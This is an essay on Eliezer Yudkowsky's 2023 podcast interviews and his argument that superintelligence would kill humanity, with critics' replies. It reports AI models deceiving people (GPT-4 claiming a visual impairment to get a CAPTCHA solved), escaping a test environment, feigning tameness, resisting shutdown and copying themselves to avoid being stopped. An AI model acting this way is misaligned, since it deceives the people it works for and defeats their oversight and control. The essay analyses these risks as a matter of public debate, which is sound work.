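# Eliezer Yudkowsky's podcast interviews of 2023 after the Bankless episode

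## The 2023 interviews and the argument Yudkowsky brought to them

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2001 he has worked on what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, or at least goals compatible with human survival. He thinks nobody is close to knowing how to do this. He expects a superintelligence (an AI that outthinks the best humans at nearly every mental task) built with current methods to kill everyone on Earth. He argued this in essays for most of two decades, many of them on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, and in 2023 he took the argument to podcasts.

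By then far more people wanted to hear about AI. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. It reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). In February 2023 Yudkowsky went on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. The hosts dropped their planned agenda once he told them what he expected to happen. In March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and more than 1,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful models.

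Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his March article for Time, he called on governments to shut down every large GPU cluster (the computer farms where companies train AI), to cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Harlan Stewart reported in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on Time's website for a week and led to "some concerned questioning" at a White House briefing. The journalist Julia Macfarlane described the same briefing as mockery when she introduced her interview with him in One Decision's *AI Pioneer* (2023).

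### The appearances

MIRI's list of its staff's media appearances, which gives months and running times, omits two of the longer conversations. One was with Ross Scott, who makes comic videos about games and posted *Discussion / debate with AI expert Eliezer Yudkowsky* on his site, Accursed Farms, on 4 May. The other, a debate with the programmer George Hotz, was broadcast live on 15 August, according to Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky* (2023).

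Logan Bartlett, a software investor at Redpoint Ventures, recorded the longest of the later interviews. In his notes to *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity*, he says he aims to bridge the divide between people who think humanity is headed off a cliff and people who see no great problem. A listing under another name for the show, Cartoon Avatars (2023), dates the interview to 6 May. Two days later, the economist Russ Roberts released *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023) on EconTalk.

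In July Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, discussed first steps for Congress with Yudkowsky on Hold These Truths (2023). The same month the writer Coleman Hughes released a roundtable with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Aaronson (2023) posted the transcript on 29 July, about a month after the recording. News outlets, including Fox News and Bloomberg, ran shorter interviews with Yudkowsky. Fox News released its interview unedited as an extra episode.

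Apart from long interviews with Lex Fridman in March and Dwarkesh Patel in April, his main appearances after Bankless were these:

| Date (2023) | Programme and host | Usual audience | Length | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | TED2023 | General, mostly online | 11 min | Talk without slides |
| April | Center for the Future Mind, Florida Atlantic University | Academic | 1 h 5 min | Live questions and answers |
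| 4 May | Accursed Farms, Ross Scott | Video-game fans | Over 2 h | Discussion, part debate |
| 6 May | The Logan Bartlett Show, Logan Bartlett | Founders and investors | 3 h 18 min (audio) | Interview |
| 8 May | EconTalk, Russ Roberts | Listeners interested in economics | 1 h 18 min | Interview, part debate |
| May | Fox News Rundown Extra, Jessica Rosenthal | US news listeners | 23 min | Interview |
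| July | The David Pakman Show, David Pakman | US politics viewers | 19 min | Interview |
| July | Bloomberg AI IRL, Nate Lanxon and Jackie Davalos | Business and technology viewers | 24 min | Interview |
| July | The Spectator's The Week in 60 Minutes | British politics viewers | 14 min | Programme segment |
| 13 July | Hold These Truths, Dan Crenshaw | US politics and policy listeners | 1 h 1 min | Interview |
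| July | Conversations with Coleman, Coleman Hughes | General, politics and ideas | 1 h 38 min | Roundtable with Aaronson and Marcus |
| 15 August | Debate with George Hotz, Dwarkesh Patel moderating | Technology enthusiasts | About 90 min | Live debate |
| 24 August | One Decision, Julia Macfarlane | World-affairs listeners | – | Interview, then discussion between the hosts |

The running times matter more than they would for most guests because many unfamiliar steps separate what listeners already accept from what Yudkowsky concludes. LessWrong readers call this distance an inferential gap. The LessWrong page *EconTalk podcast*, about the Roberts interview, includes the remark that such gaps are "hard to bridge in an hour". Stewart wrote that MIRI thought the three-hour Bartlett interview was the best of the podcasts on substance.

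Yudkowsky often tried to get his argument across with analogies or Socratic questioning, in which he asked questions meant to expose a flaw in the other person's view. Neither always worked. When Macfarlane asked how software could physically kill anyone, Yudkowsky's explanation went from ribosomes and custom proteins to bacteria as strong as diamond, and the exchange stalled over the worry that it had become too far removed from a mainstream discussion.

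### The argument

Yudkowsky's shortest statement of his argument is his April 2023 TED talk, which he gave at short notice in a six-minute slot. The talk consists almost entirely of conclusions, and he referred the audience to his 2022 essay "A List of Lethalities" for the reasons. The interviews largely give the same reasons, in enough detail for a newcomer to follow.

He starts from how companies make these systems. Engineers do not write out a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They begin with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and choose a loss function, the measure of error that training tries to lower. Suppose a language model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.3. Gradient descent then finds, for every weight at once, which direction would lower the loss,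 and nudges it that way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

If the nudges lift the probability of "Paris" to 0.2, the loss falls to about 1.6. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a system that can hold a conversation. But nobody can tell from the system's numbers what it is trying to do, if anything. Yudkowsky called them "giant inscrutable matrices" at TED and again in the roundtable that Aaronson transcribed. When Macfarlane suggested on One Decision that humanity had already been through this with the atom bomb, Yudkowsky replied that physicists can calculate exactly what goes on inside a nuclear weapon.

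A low loss shows that a system behaved well on its training examples, but not what its goal is. Training could give the same score to a network whose goal is for people to flourish, one whose goal is for people to press the thumbs-up button, and one that has learned that pleasing its trainers is the way to achieve some other goal. These networks would behave differently in conditions that training never covered, and an AI smarter than its trainers is in such conditions by definition. Yudkowsky supports this claim with the evolution analogy.

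Some listeners objected to an earlier step in the argument, the idea that a machine could want anything. Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6 and Macfarlane's co-host, said that talk of an AI's motives implies a conscious machine, which he found very hard to believe in. Macfarlane replied that consciousness was beside the point, which was an accurate account of the view on Yudkowsky's side. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. According to the summary on MIRI's list, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. A chess engine wants to win in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

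Yudkowsky's argument that an AI's goals would be bad for people uses two older ideas, both of which he had explained to Sam Harris in *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* (2018). Orthogonality is the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system does not become kind by becoming more intelligent. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. For example, an AI whose only goal is to compute digits of pi would always benefit from more chips and electricity, and it could compute no digits if somebody switched it off. It would bear humans no malice, but they use land and energy, and they might build a rival AI.

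Orthogonality is easy to grant as a claim about what is possible, but Yudkowsky's argument requires the stronger claim that the systems companies actually train will end up with goals that leave no place for humans. Those systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, so their goals are hardly a random selection from all possible goals. In his identically titled review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that he still did not know whether goals and abilities are orthogonal "in the sense that will matter in practice".

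Yudkowsky expects the smarter side to win a conflict between humans and AI, but he declines to say how. He compares the situation to playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. He cannot predict its moves (if he could, he would play as well as it does), but he can predict that it will win. He answered the objection that an AI is stuck inside a computer by asking Macfarlane to picture the first modern humans 50,000 years ago, who had no rockets but whose descendants reached the moon. He also told her about an early test of GPT-4 in which the model tried to hire a person online to solve a CAPTCHA. When the person asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a visual impairment.

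The chess comparison favors Yudkowsky's argument, since chess players start with equal forces and an AI would start with no factories. Early humans are a closer match in that respect, but they took 50,000 years. Speed therefore matters, and Yudkowsky thinks a fast takeoff is a real possibility, meaning that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to correct mistakes. On Bankless he argued that an AI better than people at everything would also be better at building AIs, so each version would speed up the next. Aaronson doubts the later stages, in which an AI builds robot factories and then releases self-replicating nanotechnology, and suspects that the story leaves out practical bottlenecks.

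Yudkowsky argued that alignment differs from other hard engineering because the first serious failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. He said at TED that the problem is not unsolvable in principle. He told Macfarlane that with eighty years and unlimited retries it would be an ordinary challenge, in which optimists would try their clever theories and fail, and a more cynical generation would then do better. He also dismissed OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do the alignment research ("AI homework", he called it), because people would have no way to check the answers.

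Yudkowsky doubts that practising on weaker systems will prepare researchers for an AI smart enough to be dangerous, because he expects such an AI to differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disagreed in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a long reply to the Bankless interview. Pope argued that improvements in what AI can do had usually combined well with existing alignment methods, and he expected that to continue. Much of the disagreement about doom depends on this question, which neither man could settle with the systems of 2023.

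Yudkowsky bases his policy on the claim that humanity would not get a second try. On One Decision, he compared AI to a reactor that produces more electricity the larger it is, but blows up the planet at some size nobody can calculate. In his best case, the US, Britain and China would agree to keep all AI chips in monitored facilities. They would also agree to destroy an illicit North Korean data centre with conventional weapons, even if North Korea made nuclear threats. Dearlove thought a moratorium on research was almost impossible and preferred something like disarmament talks.

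### The evolution analogy

Natural selection "trained" humans on a single measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including those passed on through relatives. Selection applied this measure throughout the history of life, yet hardly anyone wants to maximise copies of their genes. People want food, sex, friends and status, which tended to go with leaving descendants in our ancestors' environment. Humans later became clever enough to invent contraception, which let them have sex without having children.

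In Yudkowsky's analogy, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, the loss function to genetic fitness, and the AI to humans. Contraception corresponds to whatever a superintelligence does once it has options that its training never offered. Soares, whom MIRI quotes, adds that our ancestors never had the goal of fitness, rather than learning it and then misapplying it in a world of junk food and condoms. Nobody could have told this from their behaviour while conditions stayed the same.

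Pope (2023) makes the main objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment.) Over their lives, the animals in a generation go through many billions of steps of learning, but everything they learned is lost when they die. Evolution only shifts the balance of inherited traits slightly, according to which animals left more offspring. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that hold what the network has learned. Pope therefore argues that AI training resembles the learning an animal does within its lifetime, and that evolution is a poor guide to it.

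Pope was writing about sudden jumps in ability, but the point also applies to goals. Evolution could only change the genes that build brains, one generation at a time, so it could not correct a person's desires as they formed. A trainer can adjust the network itself after every batch of examples.

Yudkowsky did not take this up when Pope first raised it. He asked Pope for the strongest single point in the long reply to Bankless. Pope offered a passage on self-improvement but said he would most like an answer about evolution, and Yudkowsky responded on self-improvement. A fuller answer came in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the 2025 book. It grants that evolution and AI training differ and argues that the differences make matters worse. Love and friendship evolved in humans because of particular features of natural selection in our species, such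 as life in hunter-gatherer bands whose members had to cooperate, compete and find mates. An AI learns by solving synthetic problems and imitating text, which doesn't give it the same reasons to grow fond of anyone.

This is a reasonable answer to people who expect kindness to appear by itself, but it is in tension with the original analogy. The more one emphasises the differences between evolution and gradient descent, the less one can infer from the story of contraception about what gradient descent will produce. I think the analogy still works as an existence proof after Pope's objection, because heavy optimisation for one thing did at least once produce minds that wanted other things, but a single case doesn't show how often to expect this.

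A later critique, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, argues that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection and more like breeding dogs. Breeders choose the traits they want, and they have had a lot of success with tameness. But breeders can only select on what the animal shows, and Yudkowsky worries about an AI clever enough to act tame until it no longer has to.

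## The full case for investors and economists: the Logan Bartlett Show and EconTalk

Logan Bartlett and Russ Roberts both asked Yudkowsky to make his case from the beginning, for audiences that had mostly never read him. Bartlett gave him far more time. The chapter titled "The deadly stuff" starts 85 minutes into the Logan Bartlett Show episode, while the whole EconTalk episode lasts 78 minutes.

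### Three hours with an investor

Bartlett's firm, Redpoint Ventures, manages about $6 billion and has invested in Netflix, Snowflake and Twilio. He usually talks to founders and investors about building companies. With Yudkowsky he mostly asked a question and then stood back. The chapter times on his show page give a rough idea of where the three hours went:

| Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|
| What AI is, and what a fire alarm is for | 18 |
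| Yudkowsky's background, his change of mind, the Puerto Rico conference, "disaster monkeys" | 43 |
| Fast takeoff, the loss function, protein folding, "the deadly stuff" | 44 |
| Why he thinks the outcome follows, fixing problems later, GPT-4, whether AI's path is inevitable | 41 |
| Elon Musk, OpenAI and Sam Altman | 23 |
| The most optimistic path to survival | 14 |
| Why a superintelligence would pursue ending humanity | 9 |
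| The role of venture capitalists | 4 |

The fire alarm is an old theme of Yudkowsky's. In a 2017 essay he argued that people can tell from smoke that there may be a fire, and that the alarm's real use is to let them leave without looking foolish. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested something similar in 1968. Three-quarters of people sitting alone reported smoke coming into the room, but only one in ten did when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for AI, so he thinks people who wait until it is respectable to worry will wait too long.

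The history took up more than a fifth of the interview. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI) to bring superintelligence about sooner. He assumed that a mind much smarter than ours would work out what was right and do it. Bartlett spent twelve minutes on how Yudkowsky abandoned that belief, in a chapter called "Maybe AI doesn't end up automatically doing the right thing". Many newcomers start from the same assumption, and they may find it easier to drop when the person arguing against it once founded an institute on it. His change of mind makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who simply dislikes technology, though it isn't evidence that his new view is correct.

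They then turned to the AI safety conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Leading AI researchers met there with people who worried about superintelligence, and Elon Musk soon pledged $10 million for safety research. That December, Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky thinks its founding did terrible damage. He wrote on Twitter in 2021 that there had been "a nascent spirit of cooperation" until Musk made it all about which monkey got the poison banana. The phrase "disaster monkeys" in Bartlett's next chapter uses the same image of people scrambling to be first to something that will kill them.

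The interview spent thirteen minutes on Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive. That month people were arguing on Twitter about whether his worries about AI were an act. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #12* (2023), an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Yudkowsky thought Altman was sincere and therefore harder to persuade: "Conscious fakery has an off switch." Mowshowitz, who largely shares Yudkowsky's fears, agreed that Altman was sincere but thought trying to persuade him was well worth it. Ten days after Bartlett released the interview, Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable models.

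Bartlett also asked, as an investor naturally might, whether we couldn't let tech develop AI and then fix the problems. Start-ups work roughly that way. When Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up funder Y Combinator, tweeted that almost all founders learn brutal lessons in their first year, Yudkowsky asked people to imagine that whoever first tried to align a superintelligence would have as many such lessons to learn. Zvi filed this exchange under humour, but it suggests why investors might find the argument hard to accept. A venture fund can lose money on most of its companies and still do well because one big success pays for the rest, but that doesn't work if a single failure destroys the whole portfolio and kills the investors.

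In his notes, Bartlett describes Yudkowsky's view as the "recent conclusion" that AI "will inevitably lead to our demise". This leaves out Yudkowsky's condition that somebody first builds superintelligence with something like current methods. His whole policy depends on the hope that this can be avoided, so it would be pointless to someone who thinks that building it is inevitable too.

Still, he had not given Bartlett much reason to expect cheerfulness. The show notes link to his April 2022 post on "death with dignity", in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time. He suggested that people should aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds is worth one bit:

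dignity gained = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds)

Work that raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% would therefore count as about one bit, the same as work that raised it from 33% to 50%. The measure gives people a reason to keep trying when they expect to fail, but it is an odd guide to spending money, since the second project would save far more lives in expectation.

The fourteen minutes on "the most optimistic path to us surviving" followed. Yudkowsky's hopeful scenario in 2023 was usually an international halt to large training runs, with the time used to make some people smarter, perhaps through biology, so that they could solve a problem no one had yet solved. Both parts would be extraordinarily hard, and the second would probably take decades, but the plan at least includes a way for the halt to end, unlike a call for a ban alone.

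Bartlett didn't reach the chapter "Why would anything super intelligent pursue ending humanity?" until three hours and four minutes in, though for most newcomers this would be one of the first questions. Yudkowsky's answer elsewhere is that a superintelligence needn't pursue our end, since people could die as a side effect. Bartlett evidently thought his listeners would still want to ask. He may have been giving them a second chance to understand the point, or the earlier explanation may not have settled it.

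Bartlett left his own profession, investing, until last. A fund that refuses to back AI companies hardly slows them down if other funds will put up the money, which is one reason Yudkowsky wants limits on chips and training that bind everybody. But the biggest training runs are so expensive that investors are among the few people who could delay one, if enough of them refused to fund it.

### A question for an answer

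A listener described Yudkowsky's exchange with Roberts in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a thread on the discussion forum The Motte. Roberts asked, more or less, why Yudkowsky thought AIs would kill all of humanity. Yudkowsky first responded by asking Roberts to explain why they wouldn't, so that he could point out flaws in the explanation. Roberts didn't have strong arguments ready, and this pattern repeated a couple of times.

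The listener was already mostly convinced of Yudkowsky's view, but still called the interview "a train wreck of a conversation". The listener thought Yudkowsky should have used Roberts as a sounding board to get his ideas to a huge audience, but had instead tried to demolish Roberts's reasoning. Roberts remained unconvinced at the end, and the listener was sure that anyone new to Yudkowsky would have taken him for a crank.

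Zvi had seen complaints like this before he listened, and he came away with a better impression. He agreed that there were too many big words and that some of Yudkowsky's moves hadn't worked, and he wanted Yudkowsky to go through the conversation line by line before the next one. But he thought Yudkowsky had really tried to get through to Roberts in particular, and had largely succeeded. In the video, he could see from Roberts's face that many points made perfect sense to him and that others didn't. People who only heard the audio missed these reactions, which may explain some of the disagreement.

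Towards the end, Roberts brought up Scott Aaronson, who had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 2%. Roberts thought it insane that Aaronson wanted to go ahead anyway. Yudkowsky could easily have agreed, since a 2% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 160 million expected deaths. Instead he said that 2% would be very good odds and that he disagreed with Aaronson about the number. He thereby wasted the one moment when an economist with a large audience was arguing his side for him. Yudkowsky also argued for what he believed, although it went against his main message, when they discussed whether niceness and intelligence go together in people. Zvi admired this, and it should count in Yudkowsky's favour with anyone who suspects him of saying whatever frightens people most.

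A poster on LessWrong thought it was one of Yudkowsky's better recent interviews, but noted that EconTalk's usual audience had mixed feelings at best, and blamed the inferential gap. This poster had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on his way of thinking. So the three kindest or most constructive accounts of the interview all came from people who already knew the argument. They can judge whether he explained it well, but are poorly placed to say how it sounded to someone new to it. One EconTalk regular on The Motte had heard enough about AI doom and skipped the episode, so a better explanation in it would not have reached them.

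### What a counter-question can do

There is a sensible reason to respond as Yudkowsky did, by asking Roberts why AI wouldn't kill everyone. People reject Yudkowsky's conclusion for different reasons. Some think a machine can't want anything, others that a clever machine would be kind, and others that someone would pull the plug. Explaining why pulling the plug wouldn't work doesn't help someone who expects the machine to be kind. By asking, Yudkowsky could find out which explanation Roberts needed, and in a private conversation this would probably be the quickest way to make progress.

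A podcast has thousands of other listeners, and Roberts could only speak for the ones who shared his doubts. He was also a host trying to draw out a guest, with no worked-out theory of AI safety to defend. When his answers fell apart, listeners learned that Roberts hadn't got a good argument on the spot. They hadn't yet heard Yudkowsky's. (Ross Scott, whom Yudkowsky questioned in much the same way that month, did have a settled view of his own.)

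The question also shifts the burden of proof. One commenter on The Motte complained that Yudkowsky was leaving everyone else to prove him wrong. The question makes sense to Yudkowsky because he thinks survival would take a special effort, so he wants to know what people expect to save them. But he can't fairly ask for exceptions to doom until he has given some reason to think it is the default. He would have done much better to argue for his view for a minute or two and then ask Roberts the same question.

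The critic on The Motte wanted Yudkowsky to give a five-minute explanation without any jargon that an average member of Congress wouldn't know, and to practise it on people who had never heard of him and knew no mathematics or programming. He could then fill in the gaps as the host asked questions. The critic thought Yudkowsky had filled in the gaps very well with Dwarkesh Patel, who knew more about the subject and asked better questions.

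It is a good suggestion, but being brief isn't enough. Yudkowsky's TED talk a few weeks earlier was about that long, and it was almost all conclusions. A better example appeared the same month on the business channel CNBC, where Peter Berezin of the investment research firm BCA Research explained the danger in two and a half minutes. Zvi praised him for covering both instrumental convergence, without using the name, and AI improving itself. He thought this was exactly how to talk to most people. Berezin's clip suggests that the argument fits into a few minutes of plain language, at least for a listener content to hear the main steps and ask about the rest later.

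### Cowen asks for a model

Yudkowsky's episode was one of several about AI that Roberts hosted that year. Roberts, who works at Shalem College in Jerusalem and at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had already discussed ChatGPT with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in an episode of EconTalk (2023) recorded on 6 March, and he interviewed Zvi in August. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, answered Yudkowsky more directly than the other guests did, in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), released a week after Yudkowsky's.

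Cowen told Roberts that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world, and that as far as he could tell nobody had made one in twenty years. He said that people who worry about COVID or climate change have models that others can inspect, dispute and test against data, while people who worry about AI write very long pieces online that stack argument on argument and make readers anxious. He wanted them to join the discourse of science. The episode description, which Cowen posted on his blog in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), adds the political objection that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a danger that is far from certain.

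Taken literally, Cowen's "not a single model" was wrong. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when the computing power to train a transformative AI would become affordable, using biological brains and evolution as yardsticks. Tom Davidson had modelled how long AI would take to go from doing 20% of human work to doing all of it, and expected about three years. But neither model calculates whether such an AI would have goals that leave no room for people, so Cowen had a point about the step that most of Yudkowsky's critics reject.

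It is less clear that equations would help. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum later took up the challenge and built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI gets better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. According to the reader, Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, and it suggests that Cowen had asked for slightly the wrong thing. If someone simply chooses the numbers for deception and oversight, the model restates Yudkowsky's argument in a form that is easier to inspect. COVID models were useful because each day's new case counts could prove them wrong.

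Another commenter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* put the demand better by comparing AI with asteroids. Scientists who worry about an impact can point to past extinctions, search the sky for particular rocks and run small deflection experiments, and the commenter asked why people worried about AI couldn't do something similar. Researchers can't rehearse extinction, but they can check some of the steps that lead to it, such as whether training gives a model goals its makers didn't intend or whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching. Yudkowsky would reply that we learn little about a much smarter system when a weak one passes these tests. That may be true, but failures would still be informative, and he used them far more in 2025.

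Roberts was still discussing AI with Cowen in February 2026, when they recorded an episode on universities and work (EconTalk, 2026). Cowen was optimistic about both.

### Yudkowsky in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title states the argument very briefly, though it too omits the condition about current methods. The book laid out the case in order, which hosts had lacked in 2023. They could read it before an interview and ask about the part they doubted, so Yudkowsky no longer had to guess where to begin.

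He now relied more on what AI systems had already done. On Ezra Klein's podcast he pointed out that chatbots had encouraged people to kill themselves, although nobody had programmed them to. He also described a system that, when told to break into a server, got out of its test environment and did things nobody had taught it. He argued that if companies couldn't fully control these systems, they would do worse with more powerful ones. *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Sam Harris' interview with both men, came out the same day as the book and also covered deception in language models and the real-world consequences of current systems.

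This is easier to follow than an argument from evolution or decision theory, and it goes some way towards what Cowen had asked for. It supports the claim that training doesn't give reliable control, but the further claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone still depends on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. In November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book on these grounds in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs. They complained that the AI safety community had "no standard argument to respond to", so they treated the book as the nearest thing to one. They found too little empirical evidence in it, so Cowen's objection remained despite the clearer delivery.

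Listeners disagreed about how much clearer the delivery was. One LessWrong reader had looked forward to the Klein interview but was frustrated for most of it. Another didn't share Klein's reasons for hope but found them well thought out, and thought Yudkowsky never answered them clearly. A third noticed that Yudkowsky used the case of a chatbot that encouraged a boy to kill himself only as evidence that nobody had programmed it to, and didn't say that the boy had died. Most people would have mentioned the death first. On a general-interest podcast, a small omission like this can lose a speaker more goodwill than heavy jargon does.

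His interview with Chris Williamson on the popular podcast Modern Wisdom was better received. Foyle, in *Foyle's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, called it the best communication of the dangers they had ever seen from him, with sharper analogies and fewer of his unusual mannerisms. Yudkowsky also changed how he dealt with listeners getting stuck in different places. He had asked Roberts to supply the objection, but with Williamson he supplied it himself. On whether an AI can have preferences, he began, "For some people, the sticking point is", and then addressed that doubt. Listeners with other doubts could wait for him to reach theirs.

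Foyle gave Williamson some of the credit for keeping him on track. A reader who replied to the post didn't think the whole interview was worth the time, and asked whether someone could pull out the new analogies.

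## Ross Scott's objection that AI only imitates intelligence

Unlike Roberts, Ross Scott had a settled view that Yudkowsky could question. Scott is best known for Freeman's Mind, a comedy series in which he plays through the 1998 game Half-Life and voices the thoughts of its silent hero. He also reviews obscure old games, and in 2024 he started Stop Killing Games, a campaign to make publishers keep the games they sell playable. His viewers didn't follow him for AI, and he admitted at the outset that it wasn't his field.

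Yudkowsky apparently wanted a host like that. One LessWrong reader thought Yudkowsky wanted to learn how to talk to a different audience, since newcomers ask very different questions from people who know the subject. A viewer on Accursed Farms also mentioned a "request for Ross to not read in preparation". Scott's own posts about the talk don't mention one, so the claim rests on one viewer's word, though it would fit that aim. If it is true, it would be unfair to blame Scott for not knowing the standard arguments.

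Zvi's *AI #11* (2023) says Yudkowsky spent a few hours "trying to convince one particular person", probably a reference to this talk, which Zvi hadn't watched. The same issue reports a Twitter poll in which about 70% thought Yudkowsky should keep doing podcasts. Zvi agreed, as long as Yudkowsky reached bigger or smarter shows or did something different each time. The two-hour talk with Scott, who makes videos about games, met at least the last of these conditions.

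### Scott's case

Scott doesn't think he is good at arguing on the fly, so he posted a summary with the video. He thought the whole disagreement came down to whether AI would become actually intelligent as companies refined it. Yudkowsky expected that it would, while Scott saw only software that gets better at mimicking many observable signs of intelligence as people refine it.

In a video game, an enemy soldier who seems to plan an ambush may be following a few scripted rules. A programmer can add rules until players believe the soldier is thinking, but the soldier will still get stuck behind a door that the rules don't cover. The same suspicion is stronger with language models, because they are trained to produce what a person would have written. Their output would increasingly resemble human thought whether or not they were thinking.

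Scott also objected to Yudkowsky's comparison of machine learning with evolution. He wrote that two processes can share some characteristics without producing the same results, so evolution producing human intelligence doesn't show that machine learning will produce anything similar. He was right, but this only removes one reason to expect intelligent machines, without giving a reason to think they won't appear.

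He tried to supply one later in May with *Ross's Interpretation of AI Risks* (2023), a chart that sorts the dangers into current, possible and "fantasy". Everything under "fantasy" depends on superintelligence, which he didn't expect, partly because he suspected that worried people grossly underestimate how complex the brain or consciousness is. He left a space on the chart for counterarguments, and would accept that AI might threaten humanity's existence if someone could fill it with an essential fact he had missed.

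### Does it matter whether the machine really thinks?

Yudkowsky spent most of the conversation asking Socratic questions about why Scott thought AI wasn't "really" intelligent, and why that would make it safe. Scott's view is weakest on the second question. A program that imitates a great chess player well enough to make the same moves will win the same games, even if it is only imitating. Yudkowsky could therefore grant nearly everything Scott believed about real and fake intelligence and still think AI dangerous.

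This doesn't work for everything, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated addition gives the right sum, which is all a real addition does. Planning looks much more like addition, because a plan that would work for a person will also work for a machine that can carry out the same steps. Consciousness may well be more like the storm, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious.

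Some of Scott's viewers explained this more clearly than either speaker had. One wrote that an AI doing nothing but "massive pattern matching" could still cause damage if it could do complex things and its makers couldn't control it precisely. Another, PoignardAzur, answered the chart with a definition of "smarter" that doesn't depend on having an inner life. Under this definition, if you and an AI have the same resources but pursue different outcomes, the smarter side is the one better at getting its outcome.

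The conversation had gone wrong early on, when Scott asked whether a future AI would be more like a collection of useful tools or a machine made conscious by a lightning strike. Yudkowsky chose the second. The viewer who wrote about pattern matching thought he meant only that the machine's intelligence would arise in training without anyone designing it, which is his usual view. But Scott already suspected him of believing that machines would wake up, so Yudkowsky would have done better to reject both options.

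Scott cared about something like consciousness because he thought AI had no initiative of its own, which made it a tool. He asked PoignardAzur whether an average person or an encyclopedia was smarter. The encyclopedia holds far more knowledge, he argued, but a person can decide to start a farm, mine metal or look for new stars, and an AI can't unless its programming somehow gives it that initiative. PoignardAzur had already pointed out that a developer can easily add initiative with a small program that repeatedly prompts a language model for what an autonomous agent would do next. Hobbyists were doing roughly this in 2023 with a tool called AgentGPT.

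A viewer's robot vacuum cleaner kept "dying" under the refrigerator or the bed, although its charger never moved. As a related test, the viewer suggested that a generally intelligent machine should work out, without training, how not to die. This is a good example of what Yudkowsky means by instrumental convergence, though the viewer intended it as evidence for the other side. A vacuum that was good enough at planning would keep its battery charged so that it could clean the floor, even if it had no fear of death.

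PoignardAzur reminded Scott that he had been willing during the talk to grant that a machine would probably win if it could out-plan humans as humans out-plan dogs. Scott still doubted that an AI trying to make paperclips could last long. He thought it would run out of metal or money, or someone would cut its power remotely. PoignardAzur replied that a good planner would foresee this and copy itself before doing anything suspicious.

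Another viewer made the better objection that the first AIs to try anything like this would be crude. People would stop them, and an "A.I. Chernobyl" would turn the public against the technology while there was still time. On this view, a superintelligence would win if it tried, but weaker AIs would try first. Yudkowsky would have to answer that a fast takeoff would leave little time for such warnings, or that people would fail to act on them.

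### How it ended

Scott finished the conversation unsure whether Yudkowsky had made "a faith-based argument" that refining AI leads to true intelligence, or had backed up the claim and Scott was "too dumb to connect the dots". He invited his viewers to work it out. He then arranged another discussion, largely about AI and consciousness, with Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute for 5 June. In *Upcoming discussion with sociologist / statistician Jacy Reese Anthis*, Scott said he expected it to be closer to what he had been looking for. He seems to have wanted to discuss consciousness, which Yudkowsky thought was beside the point.

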